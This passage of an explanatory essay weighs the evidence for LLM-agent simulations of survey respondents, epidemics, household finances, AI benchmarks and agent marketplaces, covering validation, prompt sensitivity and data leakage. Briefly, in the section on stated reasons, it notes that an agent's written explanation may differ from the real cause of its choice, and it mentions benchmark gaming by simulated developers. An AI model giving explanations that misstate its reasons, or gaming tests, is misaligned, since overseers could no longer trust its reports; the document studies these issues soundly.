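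Simile grew out of the interview study. Three of the study's authors co-founded the company and a fourth holds shares in it, although they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. The published results support a narrower claim than Simile's. The best agents matched 72.8% of individual GSS answers, or 92% after adjusting for how consistently people repeated their own answers, but did no better than an average at predicting choices that involved money. Predicting whether patients take their medicine also means predicting behaviour. None of the studies above tested Simile's commercial twins, so they can't show that its figures are false. But the 85% accuracy figure is hard to interpret until the company says what it measured and what a simple guess would have scored.

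The choice of test questions can make simulated survey respondents look more accurate than they are. Morris, Leff and Enns ran tests for Verasight in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Their simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. In *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Morris and Leff found errors averaging 19.8 points on brand awareness, product use and demand, including a large overestimate of the share of heavy coffee drinkers. This is a problem for companies launching products, because they need answers to questions that nobody has polled before.

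Aaru, a rival that simulates whole populations, had a headline valuation of $1 billion by December 2025, according to a report that Peng and colleagues cite. Its simulated voters favoured Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election, which Trump won. A single prediction in a close race, right or wrong, is weak evidence about the method. The Senate test is more informative because it covers more races and compares the simulation with polls from the same day.

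### Is a simulated poll a measurement or a forecast?

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) distinguishes prediction from measurement in polling. Anyone can check a forecast of a ballot count once the votes are in, but a measurement has to be tied to something that already exists, such as the public's opinion today. Recht thinks LLMs are excellent at prediction, and mentions new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which LLMs predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026. But he sees no good reason to treat their answers as measurements, and he isn't sure that online panels of real people measure public opinion properly either.

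If a scandal changes people's minds tonight, a survey of real people tomorrow can detect it. LLM agents will give the same answers as yesterday unless somebody adds the scandal to their prompts, and then their answers are the LLM's prediction of how people will react. A simulated poll is therefore best treated as a forecast of a real one. Users can judge it by its record on similar questions, but they have to keep running real polls to establish that record. Jessica Hullman made a related objection on a statistics blog in 2025, arguing that researchers who want to learn something new about people must collect human data anyway to find out whether the simulation is any good.

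Hullman sees more promise in using LLMs before a study, to explore what might happen and plan the experiment. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab makes a similar distinction for political parties. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, he explains his team's guidelines on simulated focus groups, in which LLM agents play the voters. Under these guidelines, a party should not use simulated groups to understand how voters make sense of politics, because they miss the silences and embarrassment of a real discussion. It may use them to help decide what to do, depending on how much is at stake and how closely the agents resemble real voters. For example, a party could use them to brainstorm for an internal meeting, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. Novelli also warns that LLMs reproduce average behaviour better than outliers, and in politics outliers often change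 other people's minds.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University raises a different concern in the same interview. If politicians use AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeat the results to the public, the simulated opinion may help shape the real one. Later agreement between the two would then be poor evidence that the simulation had been right, as with published epidemic projections.

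*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) proposes a safer approach that combines simulated answers with real ones. Suppose 60% of 100,000 agents support a policy. The researchers also survey 500 real people and find that 55% support it, compared with 62% of the agents built to match those people. The agents overstate support by 7 points in this sample, so the researchers subtract 7 points from the original 60% to get a corrected estimate of 53%. On average, this correction removes the LLM's bias, however large it is.

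How much the agents add depends on how well they predict individuals. With plenty of agents and the best weighting, they reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation between agents' and people's answers. A correlation of 0.6 would make 500 real respondents as informative as 781. The correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found would make them as informative as 521.

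## Do lifelike agents make an accurate simulated society?

LLM agents in a simulated society affect one another instead of answering alone. Policymakers usually want a total from the simulation, such as the number of infections. That total can be badly wrong even if the agents resemble people quite closely, because they may all share the same small error, which can grow as they interact.

Suppose 10,000 agents each decide how far to cut their contacts in an epidemic. If each agent is wrong by about 20 percentage points in a random direction, the errors largely cancel, and the average is wrong by about 0.2 points (20 divided by the square root of 10,000). But the agents usually all run on the same LLM. If that LLM makes every agent cut contacts by 5 points too little, the average is wrong by 5 points, and adding more agents doesn't reduce the error.

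If a simulation overestimates people's contacts by 5 percentage points, it can show a shrinking epidemic as growing. Suppose R0 is 2.4 and real people cut their contacts to 40% of normal. R is then 0.96, and the epidemic shrinks. If the agents cut theirs to only 45%, R is 1.08, and the simulated epidemic grows. After ten rounds of infection, the simulation has more than three times as many new cases as the real epidemic.

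Interaction can also limit an error. If agents respond to deaths as in the model by Weitz and colleagues, deaths settle at a plateau, so the error doesn't grow indefinitely. But if the agents tolerate twice as many deaths as real people do before they halve transmission, the plateau is twice as high, which is a large error when planning hospital capacity.

A simulation can get the average number of contacts exactly right and still get the epidemic wrong. Suppose an infected person infects 10% of the people they meet. If everybody meets 10 people, R is 1. If half the population meets 2 people and the other half meets 18, the average is still 10, but the sociable half catches the virus nine times as often. The average infected person then has 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 2 = 16.4 contacts, and R is 1.64. LLM agents tend to vary less than real people, so a simulation that uses them could easily miss this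 difference.

### The same persona in three formats

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a simulated society depends on seemingly trivial details. One simulation was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0.

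Ye and colleagues described the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest possible payoff, in a paragraph, a bullet list and a table. They ran each version 30 times, with ten rounds per run. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. Other LLMs reacted very differently to the change of format.

| LLM | Shift in cooperation from changing the format |
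|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | About 1 point |

With 30 runs per format, the largest gaps are not plausibly due to chance. The game may have enlarged them, because an agent whose partner has just defected has a reason to defect next. Ye and colleagues suggest this kind of amplification, but their experiment didn't measure it separately. The experiment also had no human players, so it can't show which format is more realistic or whether DeepSeek's stable behavior is accurate.

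Some other changes had smaller effects. Calling the two choices "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation, as it might well do with people. Changing how the prompt presented the earlier rounds usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. A researcher could hardly have guessed that the layout of the persona would matter so much more than the layout of the earlier rounds.

The second simulation put 100 agents on a social network to discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each agent had a fixed opinion and saw only its direct neighbours' posts. Ye and colleagues measured how often agents replied to or reposted others on their own side, a sign of an echo chamber. Same-side interactions made up 46% of the total in the network where like-minded agents were least clustered and 54% in two somewhat more clustered networks, so a small change in the network made them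 the majority.

Showing agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised the figure from 54% to 57%. It ranged from 69% to 76% depending on which opinions the agents in the best-connected positions held. Longer memories and more active agents made no significant difference.

Ye and colleagues point out that sensitivity to the network is expected and doesn't by itself make the simulation fragile. Real social networks differ in how clustered they are, and a researcher can measure the clustering to say which networks a result applies to. The layout of a persona has no equivalent in a real society, so a result that depends on it reflects the software. Because the agents' opinions are fixed, the experiment also can't show whether they would persuade one another to become more extreme.

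### How researchers have validated these simulations

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour with interacting LLM agents. They searched for studies in March 2025, and one person classified them all.

Of the 35 studies, 14 mainly compared their results with well-known social patterns, such as the tendency of like-minded people to cluster. Twelve relied mainly on the judgement of people or of another LLM, and 12 on data from real people. These categories overlap because some studies had more than one main method. Validation was mainly subjective in 22 studies, including 15 where it was entirely subjective. In a typical subjective test, readers judge whether a conversation looks human. Some teams used GPT-4 instead of readers, which is a poor check because an LLM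 may favour text like its own.

Roughly half the studies made some objective comparison with evidence from outside the model, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older ABMs. But they conclude that even these studies "rarely" showed that the model was accurate enough for its stated purpose. They don't give a number, so this is their overall judgement rather than a measured rate. In their example, a simulation of how a platform's algorithm affects its users, showing that the agents write like people does little to validate the model. The researcher needs to know whether the agents share posts, react to them and form connections as people do.

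Most of the studies also relied on a single run. Since an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, one run can't show whether a result is stable or due to chance. Cost is part of the reason the studies didn't do more runs. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a modest simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions of each combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost about $5,000.

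They think LLMs may make the old validation problem worse. Nobody can trace a choice through an LLM's billions of parameters the way a programmer can trace a hand-written rule. LLMs can also portray social groups as stereotypes, and may behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data, which policy simulations often involve.

Lifelike agents also make a model less simple. A very simple ABM can be useful without matching data, because readers can follow how its few rules produce the result. A detailed ABM can be useful if enough evidence supports the detail. Larooij and Törnberg argue that LLM-agent simulations currently have neither advantage, though they see a role for such simulations in exploring ideas at an early stage. Their criticism applies to the studies they reviewed, and some later work has used much better tests.

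### Agents that decide whether to stay at home

One of the 35 studies, *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, 2023), simulated an epidemic of an invented airborne virus, Catasat, in an invented town, Dewberry Hollow. Each day, the program gave GPT-3.5 an agent's name, age, personality and symptoms, along with the share of the town that had newly caught the virus. It then asked whether the agent should stay at home all day. In the main runs, agents who went out met five others and could infect them.

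When agents received no health information, the virus spread in a single wave until it had infected almost everybody. When they knew their own symptoms, many stayed at home while ill. When they also read the daily case count, healthy agents began to isolate as cases rose. The peak was lower, the epidemic lasted about twice as long, and some runs had several waves.

Williams and colleagues compared these results with the general shape of recent epidemics and with earlier findings on how people respond to rising cases. They did not compare the simulation with data from a specific epidemic, so they had no held-out test. The waves are also weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because Weitz and colleagues had already produced waves with a one-line formula.

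*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) shows that these totals need little of the LLM's detail. It collected 462 decisions from a DeepSeek model, using the prompt from the 2023 study, and fitted a curve to them for how likely an agent was to stay at home. A simple compartmental model that used this curve instead of further calls to the LLM also gave a lower peak, and it produced one wave when R0 was high and several when R0 was low.

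Another problem is that the question in the prompt, whether an agent *should* stay at home, is a request for advice. Most people would agree that somebody with a fever and a cough should stay at home, but some people with a fever go to work. The agents may therefore be more careful than the people they represent, even if the epidemic curve looks plausible.

In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) changed other words in the same prompt and ran each version five times with 100 agents. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" had no significant effect, and neither did changing the agents' names. But at a given level of new cases, replacing "knows" with "learns" cut the share of agents who went out by about 10 percentage points.

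They also tested whether financial security would keep agents at home, using a prompt that said an agent went to work "even though" they already had enough savings. The researchers expected fewer agents to go out, but the share who did rose by about 9 percentage points. They suggest that the LLM may have inferred that someone who works without needing the money enjoys working. A minister who used this result to judge sick pay might conclude that sick pay would spread the virus, when the phrasing of one sentence could have caused the rise.

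The choice of LLM also affects how agents behave. *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation with the same main title as the 2023 study, compared 21 LLM configurations from three companies. In most of them, a given personality trait shifted agents' likelihood of staying at home in the same direction, but the size of the effect differed several-fold. Neither the size of an LLM nor its release date predicted how its agents would behave.

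An LLM can also get the direction of relationships right and still be unusable for a particular simulation. In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), Claude did best at reproducing the direction of known relationships between people's circumstances and their behaviour. But it gave every simulated person the same treatment status, which would be a serious fault in a model of hepatitis C because untreated people can keep spreading the virus.

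*The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents more closely with people, using a game played at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad. Participants' phones spread a virtual virus, and each day participants chose whether to quarantine for 5 points or stay active for 10 or 15 points and risk infection. The LLM agents received the participants' survey answers about their health beliefs and made the same daily choice.

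Like people, agents quarantined more if they believed more strongly that the disease was severe. But among people, health beliefs also changed how much the cost of quarantine mattered, and the agents didn't reproduce this. Ferencz and colleagues report that beliefs explained a similarly small part of the variation in quarantine in both groups, with scores of 0.055 for agents and 0.072 for people. This is weak evidence that the agents were accurate, since beliefs could predict behaviour equally poorly in two groups that quarantined at quite different rates.

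The LLMs produced different epidemics, with the fewest infections among agents that ran on Llama 3 70B. But Ferencz and colleagues ran each LLM only once, so part of the difference could be chance. In a separate test, they told agents that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom. The label made no significant difference to quarantine. The experiment can't show whether the LLM is insensitive to national differences or needs more than a country's name to reproduce them.

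### Prompts as hidden parameters

The guesses about behaviour in the models of 2020 were visible, so Edeling and colleagues could vary them in CovidSim. In an LLM-agent simulation, the word "learns" in a prompt and the layout of a persona also affect the result, but no list of parameters includes them. Parameter lists also omit the rule for handling unusable answers. Williams and colleagues treated an unclear answer as a decision to go out, while Ye and colleagues treated an unreadable one as a decision to defect. Fewer than 0.33% of answers in Williams and colleagues' epidemic study were unclear, so the rule probably mattered little there, but readers couldn't judge that without the percentage.

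These choices make it possible to overfit a simulation without any formal calibration. A researcher who rewrites the prompt until the agents behave sensibly and the epidemic has realistic waves is tuning the model by hand, even if they think of it as fixing the prompt. If a wrong model has a one in ten chance of matching a known curve with each wording, independently of the others, then trying 20 wordings gives an 88% chance of at least one match. Readers who see only the final prompt can't tell how many versions the researcher rejected.

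Larooij and Törnberg found that almost none of the studies trained the LLM further on relevant human data. Researchers instead adjusted prompts, usually to make the agents more believable. This resembles the informal calibration that Hazelbag and colleagues criticised in older epidemic models. LLMs add a further problem because if a company withdraws one, nobody can rerun the simulation, even with the published prompt and code.

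### Recalling the past

The training data of an LLM trained after 2020 includes accounts of the COVID-19 pandemic. These may cover when a country locked down, how residents reacted and when cases peaked. If a researcher uses the LLM to simulate spring 2020, a close match to real events could come from that data. This problem, called data leakage, makes past events much less useful for validation.

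The 2020 models had a milder version of this problem. When Rice and colleagues reran CovidSim, they also relied on data about later deaths, but they stated what they had changed. A researcher who uses an LLM can't list everything the LLM learned about the pandemic, and so can't remove that knowledge or measure its effect.

Checking a simulation against well-known social patterns carries the same risk, because the LLM was probably trained on the research that described those patterns. Agents that form echo chambers, for example, may be repeating what that research found. Larooij and Törnberg consider this a serious threat to one of the most common forms of validation in the studies they reviewed.

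Invented names, such as Catasat, make it harder for the LLM to match the scenario to particular dates and places. But an airborne virus, a national outbreak and worried scientists still resemble early 2020, so an LLM could apply what it learned about COVID-19 without recognising a specific week. That knowledge might be useful in the next pandemic, but a good match with COVID-19 wouldn't show that the knowledge carries over to, for example, a disease that mainly kills children or a public that has already lived through lockdowns.

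### Stated reasons

LLM agents can give reasons for their actions, which makes them seem easier to check than the agents in 2020 models. Carol, an agent in Dewberry Hollow, said she stayed home because she had a light cough, a potentially deadly virus was spreading, and 0.7% of the town had caught it the day before. On another day, she said she went to work because the percentage was "relatively low" and she needed the money. Both explanations sound like something a person might say.

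An agent's written explanation doesn't establish why the LLM chose its actions. The LLM may have chosen them for one reason and written a plausible explanation that gives another. Ferencz and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the LLMs behind their own agents favour responsible answers, or that the LLMs may have inferred that the aim of the game was to keep infections low. In either case, an agent could still write that it was worried about getting ill.

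Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If Carol says she is staying at home because of her cough, they can remove the cough and ask again. Williams and colleagues did something similar for the whole town by adding and removing health information, and the agents' behaviour changed as expected. This shows that the information influences decisions overall, but it doesn't confirm the explanation for any one decision. The Virginia Tech dissertation found that a trait had an additional effect on an agent's decision when the response mentioned it. The text and the choice are therefore linked, though either could influence the other.

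### What language models could add to hand-written rules

Hand-written rules also had little evidence behind them, whereas LLMs have at least passed some tests of their knowledge of people, such as predicting the results of new survey experiments. LLMs can also respond to details that nobody has written a rule for, such as a curfew with an exception for dog walkers.

The best support for this argument comes from a French study, *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026). It started with diaries in which people had recorded their contacts before the pandemic. For each week, an LLM was given the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and selected which contacts in each diary would still take place. The program combined these selections into a table of how often each age group met the others. A compartmental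 model used the table to simulate hospital admissions, which then went into the next week's prompt.

Before the pandemic, people averaged 12.7 contacts a day. For the first lockdown, three LLMs gave averages between 3.2 and 3.7, close to the 3.4 that other researchers had estimated from movement data. Mao and colleagues then used one of the LLMs, GPT-4o mini, to make four-week forecasts from 13 starting points in autumn 2020. These forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 1,298 (lower is better), compared with 2,443 when the same epidemic model used contacts estimated from movement data. Their 95% ranges contained the outcome 96% of the time.

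This is much better evidence than a realistic-looking wave, but the comparison favored the LLM. The movement-based version had to keep contacts at their latest level for all four weeks because future movements were unknown, while the LLM could adjust them as the simulated epidemic changed. A simple rule that reduces contacts when admissions rise would have the same advantage. Mao and colleagues didn't include one, so we can't tell how much the LLM's knowledge of people contributed. A standard statistical method did as well as the LLM for forecasts one week ahead.

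The LLM's contacts also needed correction. Mao and colleagues multiplied all contacts by a factor fitted to hospital admissions, and its median for GPT-4o mini was 1.59 over the full study period. The factor also covers influences on transmission other than contacts, so it doesn't directly measure the LLM's error. Still, the overall level of transmission depended on calibration to real admissions as well as on the LLM.

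Mao and colleagues ran a stronger test of who was meeting whom by fitting the model only to total admissions and holding back the figures for each age group. With unchanged pre-pandemic contacts, the corrected model came within about 2% of the total, but it predicted 24% too many admissions among adults under 65 and 10% too few among older people. With GPT-4o mini's contacts, the errors fell to 10% too many and 3% too few, so the LLM had added useful information about how behaviour differed by age. Contacts estimated from movements also did well, and no method was best for every age group.

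Leakage could still explain part of this success. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and found similar results whether they removed more clues or told the LLM which epidemic it was. This makes it less likely that the LLM was recalling particular weeks. But it could have learned how people behave in lockdowns from accounts of these same lockdowns, and Mao and colleagues accept that only a new epidemic can settle the question.

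The forecasts were worst when France tightened its restrictions after the forecast date, because the LLM had no information about the new policy. When Mao and colleagues supplied the policies that France adopted, the average error grew from 2.8% after one week to 21.7% after four. They also simulated policies that France didn't adopt. Closing schools cut simulated contacts by 15.9%, while delaying the end of a lockdown by a week cut them by only 2.9%, although both policies had the same score on a standard index of strictness. A rule based only on that index would have predicted the same reduction for both. The LLM's prediction is plausible, but nobody knows whether it is right, because neither policy was tried.

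Better evidence would come from an epidemic that starts after the LLM's training ends. Researchers would save their forecasts in advance, repeat them with several prompts and LLMs, and compare the agents' contacts with diaries that real people kept during the same weeks. They would also run the same epidemic model with the LLM replaced by a simple rule for how people respond to rising hospital admissions. If the LLM did better than the rule when a government introduced an unfamiliar measure, the most likely explanation would be what it learned about people in training.

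## Can simulations predict the effects of deploying AI?

Researchers also use large simulations to study what AI might do to the economy. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of Americans' work AI could do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the companies, funders and regulators that respond to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market where AI agents buy and sell. *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates household finances. It isn't about AI, but studying how families would cope with AI layoffs would require a similar simulation.

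| Simulation | Agents | What decides their behaviour | LLM agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceberg Index | 151 million US workers | Nothing yet, because the published results only add up skills and wages | No |
| S2-MAS | 12 million invented households | A small language model, trained on survey answers, that picks from a list of options | Only in a loose sense |
| AI Evaluation Ecosystem | Six AI developers, four types of funder, a regulator, an evaluator, the media and 51 groups of consumers | LLMs for developers, funders and the regulator, and written rules for the others | Some |
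| Magentic Marketplace | Assistants for 100 customers and 300 businesses | LLMs | Yes |

### The Iceberg Index

Each worker in the Iceberg Index has an occupation, a county and a set of skills. Chopra and colleagues listed more than 13,000 AI tools and used an LLM to judge which skills each tool could perform, then reviewed its answers by hand. The index is the total wage value of the skills that at least one tool was judged able to perform. In computing and technology jobs, where people already use AI most, it comes to 2.2% of US wages, or about $211 billion. For administrative, financial and professional work, it comes to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion.

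The simulated workers don't lose jobs, retrain or move, and Chopra and colleagues leave simulations of how firms adopt AI to future work. In principle, a large spreadsheet could therefore produce the 11.7% figure. The paper nevertheless presents the project as a way for governments to test policies before spending billions on them.

The team reports two validation tests. In the first, 85% of common career moves were between occupations that the model rated as similar. This supports the model's description of human skills, but it doesn't test whether AI can perform them. In the second, the team sorted states into three groups by exposure and compared the groups with use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The groups matched for 69% of states, compared with roughly a third or a little more by chance. But this test used the 2.2% index for technology jobs, so it does little to support the 11.7%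 figure. The headline figure depends most on the LLM's judgements about skills. The team set aside 300 occupations to check those judgements but doesn't report a score for that check.

Chopra and colleagues also report that the index placed 18% of states too high and 13% too low. This small difference is weak evidence that the index detects exposure before adoption arrives, which is how they interpret it. If both rankings have groups of the same sizes, a state that the index places too high must push another too low.

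The paper cites the software's earlier uses, including epidemic response, as validation. MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) likewise says that the workforce model shares its foundation with COVID-19 modelling. These earlier uses are evidence that the software can handle large populations, but good results on vaccination wouldn't show that it can predict hiring.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

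The index measures exposure, the share of work that AI could technically do. Adoption is how much of that work firms give to AI, and displacement is the loss of jobs that follows.

Suppose AI could do 40% of the work of 100 bookkeepers, so their exposure is 40%. If a quarter of them work for firms that adopt the tools fully, AI does 10% of the work. With the same 40% exposure, those firms might cut ten jobs, keep everybody and take on more clients, or even hire more bookkeepers if cheaper bookkeeping attracts enough new clients.

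Chopra and colleagues write that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects". But the headline of *MIT report*, a Fortune article (Smith, 2025), was that AI "can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". A reader who applied that to 151 million workers would conclude that AI could replace about 18 million people. TechRadar's *More job cuts on the way?* went further and described the index's hidden exposure as "'hidden' redundancies". Both articles mention further down that the index doesn't forecast job losses. As with the inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths, the number was presented as an estimate of something it doesn't measure.

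Smith also wrote that the figure covers work AI can do at a competitive cost, but the paper's definition of an automatable skill doesn't include cost.

Smith reported that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah were using the index to plan for changes in their workforces. A North Carolina state senator and a member of Utah's AI policy office co-wrote the paper. According to the MIT Media Lab, Tennessee's AI plan for 2026 made the index the state's official way of tracking how AI affects its workforce. The index is a reasonable guide to where a state should look first, but it is poorly suited to monitoring impact. It would rise when new tools came out even if no firm in Tennessee bought them, and it wouldn't change if firms there began laying people off because of tools already on the list.

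### Household finances

Li and colleagues, most of them at the University of Hong Kong, constructed 500 million household profiles from survey data and simulated 12 million of them. YN-mini, the model used to simulate households' choices, has 421 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. It takes a household's circumstances as input and scores a fixed list of options instead of generating text. A separate program then calculates the household's cash and debts month by month. The households don't affect one another.

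YN-mini correctly predicted 74.6% of survey answers that it hadn't seen in training. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have scored 71.8%. The other 13 models in the full test, including much larger ones, all scored lower than that.

In the main run, each household could put off a purchase or borrow to pay for half or all of it. When Li and colleagues raised both the price of the purchase and the credit limit from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, average spending over the year rose by 2,887 yuan. All 2.36 million households whose decision-maker was 65 or older put off the purchase in both cases. Real pensioners surely vary more, and Li and colleagues say this pattern needs checking against actual demand before anyone uses it for forecasts.

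The language of the prompt mattered even more. In a smaller trial based on 207 survey records, a similar change raised spending by 17,148 yuan with English prompts and by 1,194 yuan with Chinese ones. The 12-million-household run used English. Simulating more households makes the average more precise, but it doesn't help determine which language gives the better answer.

Li and colleagues also tested their models on a real policy, China's income tax cut of October 2018, using spending records from 1,060 households. This is a much better test than most LLM-agent simulations have had, although the team couldn't rule out that some of these households had appeared in the training data. The most accurate model, a larger one with nine billion parameters, had an average error of 51,312 yuan in predicting a household's annual spending, and its average forecast was about 20% too low. Assuming that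 each household would spend the same as before gave an average error of 52,421 yuan, only 2% more.

It did badly at predicting how much of a tax cut people would spend, which is what a finance ministry would want to know. The cut was worth about 221 yuan per household over the simulated months. The nine-billion-parameter model predicted that households would spend 904 yuan less in response, while the four-billion-parameter version predicted that they would spend 503 yuan more. YN-mini, which made the choices for the 12 million households, predicted a fall of 2,006 yuan. Its average error in annual spending was 72,430 yuan, far larger than the error from assuming no change.

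The paper presents the system as a way to study how households differ. *Persona Simulation Scales to 500 Million Households* (Voss, 2026), a news article about an earlier version of the system, suggested that central banks and governments could use it to test interest rates and stimulus packages. The article reported the system's 74.55% accuracy but omitted the 71.8% accuracy of always choosing the most common answer. It also treated the speed of the run, under four hours on 14 processors, as making policy modelling practical, but speed does not show that a simulation is accurate.

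### The institutions that evaluate AI

Dave and colleagues asked whether benchmarks would be more trustworthy if evaluators kept the questions private. In their simulation, developers decide each month how to divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes scores, consumers choose a developer, and funders and the regulator respond. The output is the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well the model serves the users whose needs the benchmark is supposed to reflect.

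Making all the benchmarks private shrank this gap on 10 of 13 and widened it on the other three, including tests of clinical and legal reasoning. A score in the simulation is a weighted sum of a model's capabilities, and Dave and colleagues assumed that a private test weights them a little differently from the public version. Suppose a medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, and a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning, for a total of 0.57. If the private version's weights are 45% and 55%, the total rises to 0.61 although the model is no more useful to a doctor. A score that already overstated the model's usefulness would then overstate it more.

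The validation is unusually thorough for this kind of work. The team replaced the LLMs with simple written rules, and the direction of the effect stayed the same on 12 of 13 benchmarks. When private tests kept the public weights, the consistent widening disappeared. Shorter sets of runs with two other LLMs gave the same ordering of the policies. The team also kept words such as "gaming" out of the prompts to avoid suggesting the expected result to the agents. They specified that the simulation should get the direction of each effect right, but not its size.

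All of these checks compare the simulation with other versions of itself. They are good evidence that the result follows from the assumptions. But the researchers chose the benchmark weights themselves and didn't test whether any real private benchmark shifts credit in this way. They call the simulation a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market".

Other results support that caution. Across 50 runs, one developer's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, depending largely on when serious safety incidents happened. In another test, the team announced that an open-source developer had matched its rivals at about a tenth of the training cost, much like the Chinese company DeepSeek's release in January 2025. In the first run, four of the five other developers raised research's share of their budgets by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three repeats, the changes ranged from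 a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4. A researcher who saw only the first run might have reported an arms race, but Dave and colleagues drew no conclusion about how developers would respond.

### Markets run by AI agents

The LLM agents in Magentic Marketplace represent AI shopping assistants and AI sales agents, which would run on the same LLMs in a real market. Testing how the simulated agents behave therefore partly tests how real ones would behave. This is an advantage over the other simulations, where LLM agents stand in for people.

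In a simulation by Bansal and colleagues, each customer wants certain dishes or services at a good price, and an AI assistant has to find a business that offers them. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, so they could calculate the best possible result. Some assistants came close to it when the search tool listed the three best matches. They did worse with a more realistic search tool, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Assistants also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by improving its prices.

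This is useful evidence about faults in particular LLMs, but weaker evidence about what a real market would look like, because the simulation doesn't include learning. Real businesses would notice that fast replies win, and developers would try to correct the fault. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their market is static and suggest adding repeated dealings.

Small design choices can also create an apparent policy effect. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, simulated hotel bookings between LLM buyers and sellers. They tested two platform rules, one that stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and one that stopped them from forcing extras into the basic price. At first, the rules together seemed to raise the combined gains of buyers and sellers by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units with small, medium and large versions of an LLM. Then the researchers noticed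 that agents under the rules also used a different format for offers and a different method of choosing. When they made both the same for agents with and without the rules, the effects were +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8 units.

Zhu and Chang then repeated the four cases with the largest gains. The average gain fell from 229 to about 38, and the range included zero. In a very small test, sellers told to push harder for profit earned less than ordinary sellers, so it's unclear whether the agents were pursuing profit at all. Zhu and Chang concluded that their study couldn't show whether the rules work.

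Agents that stand in for human traders may not behave like them, which is the problem of realism discussed earlier. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared LLM agents with people in an earlier laboratory experiment that used the same set-up. Some LLM sellers kept trading at a loss when they could have stayed out of the market, whereas only about 50% to 60% of human sellers took part.

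Real markets run by AI agents could provide better tests. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents acting for the company's employees made 186 deals for real goods, worth just over $4,000 in total. A researcher could give simulated agents the same goods and budgets and compare their deals with the real ones. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) similarly proposes comparing a simulation's ranking of competing AI systems with a real ranking.

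### Why is this harder than an epidemic?

CovidSim's developers could draw on past influenza pandemics and the outbreak in Wuhan, but AI of this kind has not spread through an economy before. Chopra and colleagues had to test their index on career moves from before AI and on AI use in the technology sector, and they accept that other sectors may differ. They compare the index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where earthquakes are likely but not when they will happen. The comparison is limited because seismologists draw such maps from records of past earthquakes, and no comparable records exist for AI.

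Epidemic modellers also had a daily count of deaths, which was flawed but measured the outcome they cared about. Nobody keeps an equivalent count of jobs lost to AI, and a firm that decides not to replace a retiring clerk may leave no record of why.

AI also changes faster than most viruses. The US COVID-19 hub's scenarios stayed realistic for 22 weeks on average before a new variant made them outdated, and new AI models arrive at least as often. Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025. About a year later, Li and colleagues were comparing their system with GPT-6 Astra. By the time a regulator reads about a fault found in a simulation, newer models may no longer have it, but they may have others.

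Finally, firms and workers can react to the predictions, as the public did to epidemic projections. If a simulation predicts that AI will soon do accounting, companies may stop hiring accountants before the software is good enough, and students may avoid the profession.

### Has AI already cost young people jobs?

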